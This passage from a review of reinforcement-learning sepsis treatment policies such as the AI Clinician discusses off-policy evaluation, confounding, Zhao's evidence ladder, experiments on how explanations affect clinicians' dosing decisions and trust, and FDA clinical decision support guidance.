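The developers' other comment on this patient supports their critics' case. They noted that the patient's clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. They thought something outside the record probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data. But they added that they did not claim to have excluded such patients from their own data. The AI Clinician may therefore have learned from decisions whose reasons were missing from its inputs.

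The reply and the 2018 paper, which share three authors, both explain the no-drug policy's estimate by pointing out that it counts only the healthiest patients. The developers deny that their own policy benefited in this way. They argue that if it had, it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them.

This argument doesn't work, because the AI Clinician's doses came from policy iteration. Importance sampling was used only to score the result and help select one of the 500 models. A bias in the scoring would not show up as a preference for withholding drugs. The 25 matching patients with short stays also show that an active treatment policy's score can come from unusual patients. Even with the AI Clinician's softened test policy, a single departure from its recommended dose cut a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000.

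Jeter and colleagues make a related mistake when they suggest that the program learned to avoid treating very sick patients because importance sampling would then not penalize it for their deaths. Policy iteration does not create this incentive. Confounding and rare treatments are more likely causes of the behavior.

They also asked for evidence that the AI Clinician's transition probabilities fit the data. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real figure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model made by counting transitions will reproduce the average mortality almost automatically if simulated patients start in the same states as the real ones, even if those states omit something important. The last column of the table above also reproduces the doctors' 64.5% exactly, even though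 it is wrong about the drug.

The two sides also disagreed about the four-hour time windows. Suppose a patient's pressure is 55 mm Hg for one hour, a doctor starts norepinephrine, and the pressure stays at 75 for the next three hours. The four-hour average is 70, so the patient appears to have had adequate pressure while on a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that a program could learn from such windows to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them, and a surrogate would reproduce that rule without showing where it came from. The developers accepted that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026) has since found that windows of one or two hours gave the best and most stable performance overall, though the pattern depended on how the policies were trained.

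### When estimators disagree

Later work has not removed the doubts about evaluation. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of the learning algorithms varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the MDP formulation, and random baselines sometimes outperformed the algorithms.

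*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares LURE, an estimator that allows for actions hidden from the data, with a baseline estimator, DRL. It applies both to two much simpler policies, one that always gives intravenous fluid and one that never does. The outcome is based on SOFA, so lower values are better.

| Policy | DRL estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
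| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

DRL finds no clear difference between the policies, while LURE clearly favors giving fluid. Anyone can understand both policies completely without a surrogate, but researchers still can't tell from the records which is better unless they can justify one estimator's assumptions.

Agreement between estimators would not show that the treatment is right either. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats such agreement as a diagnostic, because different estimators can share the same faulty assumptions. In the example with 200 patients, every estimator that adjusts only for the recorded measurements would make the same mistake about the drug.

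### The evidence ladder

Zhao's review arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six rungs. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The last column below suggests where surrogates could contribute, although Zhao does not assign them a place on the ladder.

| Rung | Question | What a surrogate could add |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Rules that reveal a badly chosen reward or a missing treatment |
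| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Groups of patients in which to check who received which treatment |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Nothing |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | A way to see which rules change when the reward or the patients change |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Part of what doctors see, so the study has to test it too |
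| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | A way to see how an updated policy differs from the old one |

Zhao's review warns that a plausible post-hoc explanation is not evidence of causal faithfulness. It also recommends an "evidence card" for each study, listing the effective sample size, the share of decisions that lack reliable support in the data, the policies that researchers rejected, and the highest stage of evaluation the study reached. The AI Clinician had not been tested prospectively when its developers described it in their reply as "nowhere near ready" for clinical use.

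A policy that departs further from current practice needs more evidence, since less of what it proposes has ever been tried. Applying a policy to new patients can also make its faults worse. Ren and Liao tested two sepsis policies on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. In one audit, MedDT had a sensitivity score of 0.10 and the other policy scored 0.01, where lower is better. They think MedDT relies on correlations with past actions, which becomes more hazardous as patients differ more from those in the training data. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so another hospital might be a harder test.

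### Showing clinicians the records behind an estimate

Most explanations describe the policy, but researchers can also explain the estimate of its value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the individual records that affect this estimate most. A transition is one recorded step of a patient's treatment, and its influence is

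|v̂₋ⱼ − v̂| / |v̂|,

where v̂ is the estimated value of the policy and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate after removing transition j. In their experiments, clinicians review any transition whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%.

With importance sampling, the unit is a whole patient record. Suppose an estimate depends on 25 equally weighted patients, of whom 20 survived and five died. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, the estimate is 60. Removing one survivor lowers it by 2.8%, to 58.3. Removing one patient who died raises it by 11%, to 66.7, so a clinician would have to review all five deaths.

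If clinicians consider the flagged transitions typical, researchers can have somewhat more confidence in the estimate. If not, researchers can correct or remove the suspect data, limit the claim to patients those data don't affect, or reject the estimate. They don't need an expert when an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, because the data then can't support an evaluation.

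Gottesman and colleagues tested this on simulated cancer patients, where they knew the true answer. With plenty of data, the program flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With too little data, the program found an influential sequence that ended in a dead end, and the error was 38%. In two further cases, it flagged transitions for review. The error was 8% when these were typical of the treatment and 23% when they were extreme outliers.

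They then evaluated a policy for low blood pressure on 346 stays from MIMIC-III, which contained 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended whatever clinicians had most often done for the 50 most similar patient states. An intensive care doctor reviewed the six transitions that exceeded the 5% limit. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure fell sharply and nobody treated it. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor judged that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. When the researchers replaced the low reading with the previous normal value of 80 mm Hg, the transition no longer had a high influence.

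In another transition, a patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but treatment appeared only in the next step. The doctor attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition no longer exceeded the limit either.

These errors would be very hard to find with a surrogate, because they are in the records used for evaluation and not in the policy's decisions. Influence analysis can miss confounding, though, because it looks for single records with a large effect, and confounding can come from thousands of records that each have a tiny one. If the 200 patients in the earlier example were 20,000, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and the estimate would be just as wrong. Influence also depends on the estimator. On the same simulated data, three kinds of importance sampling each had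 a different set of most influential patients.

### Finding a dangerous rule

A surrogate can show clinicians a rule that they have good reason to reject, although it can't show that a treatment works. A doctor who reads "withhold vasopressors when organ failure is severe" will probably object at once, even though the estimated mortality of 54% under the same policy looks favorable. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) recommend this kind of inspection because statistical evaluation can miss such errors, and they want experts to review every stage of the work, including the states and the rewards.

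Clinicians' objections can be wrong. Jeter and colleagues consider vasopressors harmful for patients with normal blood pressure, whereas Komorowski and colleagues argue that many patients might do better on a low dose and less fluid, citing a 2019 trial in which earlier vasopressors controlled shock more often. Later trials have not shown that starting early improves survival, so neither side can settle the question by reading the policy's rules, and a surprising but plausible rule needs to be tested in a trial.

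Developers should investigate any rule that looks dangerous before anyone uses the policy. They should first confirm that the policy itself follows the rule. They can then count how many similar patients went without the drug, and ask clinicians to read some of those patients' records for signs of comfort care or other missing reasons. If the data can't support the rule, developers should prevent the policy from withholding the drug in that situation. Zhao advises against relying on a large negative reward for this, because higher rewards elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

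## How explanations affect clinicians' decisions and trust

A doctor who reads a dangerous rule in a surrogate tree may well object to it, but at the bedside doctors see one recommendation at a time, perhaps with a short list of reasons. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether such reasons change what clinicians prescribe. None of the experiments with clinicians described here used a surrogate of a treatment policy, though the closest used surrogates of the AI Clinician's patient clusters.

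### Warranted trust and automation bias

Trust in a system is warranted if people rely on it more when its advice is good than when its advice is bad. If clinicians accept a share g of good recommendations and a share b of bad ones, the difference g − b measures how well they tell the two apart.

An explanation makes clinicians' trust better warranted only if it widens the gap between the rates at which they accept good and bad recommendations. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones, and an explanation raises both rates by 20 percentage points. They now trust the system more, but the gap is still 40 points and they accept twice as many bad recommendations as before. To measure the effect on the gap, researchers need to test both good and bad recommendations, each with and without the explanation.

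Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, describe automation bias as the tendency to accept a computer's answer as correct and then ignore contradictory information or not look for it. For example, a doctor might follow a recommendation for norepinephrine without checking whether a faulty sensor caused the low blood pressure reading. They consider the opposite error, algorithm aversion (an inappropriate reluctance to use the system), less dangerous in medicine because the patient then gets the usual care.

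An explanation could reduce automation bias by giving the doctor something to check, or increase it by making the advice look better supported. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which explained advice had more influence than unexplained advice, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference.

### Whether explanations change the dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor set hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In the other 12, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses,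 or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions.

| Added to the patient's data | Average difference in fluid (mL per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
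| AI Clinician's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured against the doses doctors chose using the patient's data alone. They were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses, and the explanation added no measurable influence. The figures count changes in either direction, so they measure reliance on the advice rather than the quality of the decisions, which could not be judged without an agreed correct dose.

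The explanation listed the five measurements closest to the average of the patient's cluster. It came directly from the clustering, without a surrogate, and it is a poor guide to why the patient belongs in that cluster. For example, if two clusters both have an average sodium of 140 mmol/L but have average lactates of 2 and 6, a patient with a sodium of 140 and a lactate of 3 belongs in the first. Sodium ranks above lactate because it matches the average exactly, even though only lactate distinguishes the clusters. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment therefore shows that a weak explanation had little effect, and a better one might have had more.

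Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, got a similar result with a different kind of explanation. They retrained the AI Clinician on newer records and showed 24 intensive care clinicians four patients each. The clinicians saw the first patient without AI advice, the second with a recommendation in words, the third with a chart of important variables, and the fourth with a chart of five alternative treatments. The team chose cases in which the policy's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

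To make the chart of variables, they trained a separate model for each of the 750 clusters to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then used SHAP to find the five variables that contributed most. These models are surrogates of the clustering, so they help explain why the policy puts a patient in a certain cluster but not why patients in that cluster get a certain dose.

The clinicians decided whether to start or increase each drug, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They made the same choice as the policy for both drugs about 42% of the time with each version of the advice, compared with 33% without advice. They made only 24 decisions with each version, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the study could have missed a moderate effect.

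The clinicians' opinions changed more than their decisions did. On seven-point scales, they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of variables than with words alone, and they rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Part of this rise may reflect growing familiarity with the system, because the clinicians always saw the versions in the same order. Their confidence in their own choices did not change significantly.

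In the experiment with 86 doctors, ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. For a developer, asking clinicians whether they find an explanation helpful is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they act on it.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues also asked the clinicians to think aloud. Seven of the 24 never let the advice affect a decision. Three either accepted each recommendation completely or ignored it, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. They might accept the advice on one drug and reject it on the other, change the amount, or delay part of the treatment. One agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but preferred to give fluid first and start the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't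 respond.

As Zhao points out, clinicians who modify or override recommendations create a joint policy that differs from the one the researchers evaluated. If clinicians accept the advice in a share r(s) of cases in state s, and otherwise treat the patient in their usual way, the joint policy is

μ(a | s) = r(s) × 1[a = π(s)] + (1 − r(s)) × c(a | s),

where π is the learned policy, c(a | s) is the probability that clinicians would give treatment a without advice, and the bracket is 1 when a is the recommended treatment and 0 otherwise. An explanation can therefore affect patients without changing the learned policy, because it can change r.

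The formula assumes that clinicians accept all of a recommendation or none of it, but a clinician who negotiates can arrive at a treatment that neither the clinician nor the policy would have chosen alone. In 36 of the 72 decisions made with AI advice, clinicians chose differently from what most senior doctors in the study had chosen without it. Only six of those 36 fully matched the policy.

Accepting only part of a policy's recommendation could be harmful even if the policy's plan and the doctor's are both reasonable. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor with little fluid, while the doctor would give plenty of fluid and no vasopressor. If the doctor accepts the low fluid dose but delays the vasopressor, the patient gets less treatment than under either plan. Explaining each drug separately might make such combinations more likely, unless the explanation also showed that the doses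 depend on each other. Zhao recommends that studies record how the system presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they override it.

### How clinicians judge the reasons

Clinicians compare the reasons they see with what they know about the disease. One participant in Sivaraman and colleagues' study asked why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measurement related to kidney function, would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation. The chart explained only the cluster, so it did not contain the answer. A tree distilled from the policy would at least have shown which combination of measurements predicted fluids, though not why fluids would help.

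Another participant assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart and spent time guessing why it wasn't on the chart. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points more difficult on a seven-point scale when they saw advice with alternative treatments than when they saw no advice. Extra effort can be useful if it makes a doctor consider a neglected option, but it is wasted on puzzling over a chart that explains something else.

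Many clinicians also relied on information that the policy didn't have. Eleven said they would next examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether the heart would respond to more fluid. A surrogate can't show how such a test would affect the policy's choice, but doctors can see from its list of inputs that the policy didn't use the test.

Nagendran and colleagues (2023) note that a program may find patterns that doctors do not usually see in practice. Doctors who judge an explanation by its plausibility may therefore reject good advice because its explanation seems odd. They may also accept bad advice because its explanation lists familiar variables such as lactate and blood pressure.

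Lakkaraju and Bastani created misleading surrogates with a program that excluded race and gender from the explanation and favored variables that users wanted to see. The law students in their bail experiment trusted the model far more after seeing such an explanation than after seeing the model itself.

This result probably applies best to a hospital committee that has to approve a system, because its members, like the students, would judge a whole model from a general description. A clinician treating a patient can also judge the recommended dose directly. The students said whether they would trust the model but did not use it, and in the sepsis experiments participants' opinions did not match their behavior. The effect may also be smaller in clinical settings, because few clinical variables provoke objections as strong as those to race in a bail decision. A sepsis surrogate that concealed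 a policy's use of ethnicity would be a close equivalent, but most readers would find it harder to recognize the problem if the surrogate concealed the policy's reliance on doses already given.

### Good advice and bad advice

Intensive care doctors reject most recommendations that are obviously dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. The AI system was fictitious, and its recommendations were safe for four patients and unsafe for two, with extremely high or low doses of fluid or vasopressor. Physicians set the doses before and after seeing each recommendation, and said whether they would stop the system from giving the treatment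 automatically.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In the notation used earlier, g is 71% and b is 17%, a gap of 54 points. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Less extreme errors would probably be harder to spot.

The doses suggest that trust was less well warranted than this. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as

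(final dose − initial dose)/(recommended dose − initial dose).

A physician who first chooses 100 mL per hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has an influence score of 0.25. This score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Physicians may therefore reject an unsafe recommendation and still move part of the way towards it.

Each recommendation came with four explanations: a sentence comparing its Q-value with those of other treatments, a predicted change in mortality, the five most important variables, and the three training examples that had influenced the system most. The researchers wrote these for the fictitious system without using a surrogate. The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Looks per explanation rose from 75 with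 safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but the difference was not significant, and Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect one. Physicians did not look back at the patient's monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice.

The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped physicians reject bad advice, because it had no condition without them. The explanations for a given patient were also identical whether the advised dose was safe or unsafe, so ignoring them may have been sensible.

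Only one experiment described here reports results for both good and bad advice, each with and without an explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), so the researchers could measure decision quality. Each clinician saw eight correct and four incorrect simulated recommendations.

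Recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo saying only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes, four features of the patient's history, or experts' rules for prescribing. The study did not use a surrogate. The last column of the table weights the scores for correct and incorrect recommendations two to one, matching their proportion in the study.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice | Combined score |
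|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. Incorrect advice significantly lowered the score, to 0.299 on average, while correct advice raised it to 0.384, which was not a significant change. Clinicians scored lowest when incorrect advice came with a list of the patient's features, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that such explanations can make overreliance worse.

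The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the significant comparison, between 0.262 and the score without advice, combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanation. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between 0.262 and 0.298, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The study shows that bad advice did harm and gives no sign that a list of features protected clinicians from it. The prescribing rules may have helped, but the differences are small.

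Clinicians were about equally confident whether they received correct advice, incorrect advice or none, so their confidence was not a useful sign of a poor decision. Familiarity with machine learning seemed to matter more than the explanation. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The second group's skepticism did not improve their accuracy, which fell slightly as familiarity rose.

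*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* also measured decision quality. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without help, with the AI system's dose, and with both the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared their choices with an expert panel's and found a slight improvement that was not significant.

A test of a sepsis surrogate could combine the best parts of these designs. A panel of experts would first judge each recommendation safe or unsafe, and the same surrogate would explain every recommendation, so that the explanation changed with the advice. For an unsafe recommendation, the path through the tree might read "organ failure severe, therefore no vasopressor". If clinicians rejected unsafe advice more often when they saw the path, and accepted safe advice at least as often as without it, the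 surrogate would have made their trust more justified.

### Reassurance about a single patient

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify decisions about individual patients. One of their examples is a heat map that marks the part of a chest X-ray that a program relied on for its diagnosis. The marked area may contain a patch of diseased lung, the edge of the heart and irrelevant details. The map doesn't show which of these the program used, so the doctor is likely to assume it was the diseased patch.

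A surrogate doesn't show why a policy uses a variable. If a tree path includes high lactate, a doctor may assume that the policy uses lactate as a sign of poor blood flow. The policy may instead reflect a pattern in its training records, in which patients with high lactate received a certain drug.

Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms are only partly understood, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Clinicians in the sepsis experiments expressed similar views. Several of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants said their trust would depend on evidence they had read before using the system. The 86 doctors in the 2023 experiment rated evidence from randomized trials as more important to their use of an AI system than observational evidence (3.33 versus 3.01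 on a five-point scale).

Julia Amann and colleagues (2022) examined a system that helps emergency call handlers recognize cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on who uses the system, what part it plays in the decision, how well developers have validated it, and whether a suitable explanation is technically feasible. Rudin instead recommends using a readable model from the start.

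Validation is also limited, because a trial measures the average effect, and a policy that lowers mortality overall can still recommend the wrong dose for one patient. Festor and colleagues call the resulting problem a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend unusual treatments, and doctors then have to decide whether each one is an improvement or a mistake. Ghassemi and her colleagues are right that current explanations do not settle this, but a successful trial would not settle it either.

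### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version dated January 29, which replaced one issued on January 6.

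Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from FDA device regulation. The fourth is that it must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when treating an individual patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software outside the exemption counts as a device. A system that fails the fourth criterion is therefore subject to FDA regulation, but not automatically banned.

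Law firms' summaries of the guidance indicate what the review should involve. According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that clinicians should get relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown.

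A surrogate could give doctors some of the information they need to judge a recommended dose. A path through a small tree lists the patient's measurements that predict the dose, in words a doctor can check, and the program could flag any that are missing. But the path doesn't describe the records the policy learned from or how its developers tested it. The tree is also a different model from the policy, so a doctor could review the path carefully and still be wrong about the policy.

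Even a perfectly faithful path would leave out the most important part of the case for a treatment, the evidence that it works. Given the path "lactate above 4, therefore norepinephrine", the doctor can check the lactate but not whether norepinephrine helps such patients. The doctor would learn more from published trials, or from a clear statement that there are none.

Doctors treating sepsis may also have little time to review an explanation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA thinks software intended for time-critical decisions may not allow an independent review. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but starting a vasopressor in septic shock would probably qualify. An analysis in the National Law Review says the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. A system that recommends doses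 for septic shock would therefore probably count as a device even with a very good surrogate. In the 2023 experiment, doctors took about 80 seconds per case when no patient was waiting for treatment, and the explanation did not significantly change that time. In an emergency, a doctor might have no more time than that to read the path, check the measurements and decide whether to follow the advice.
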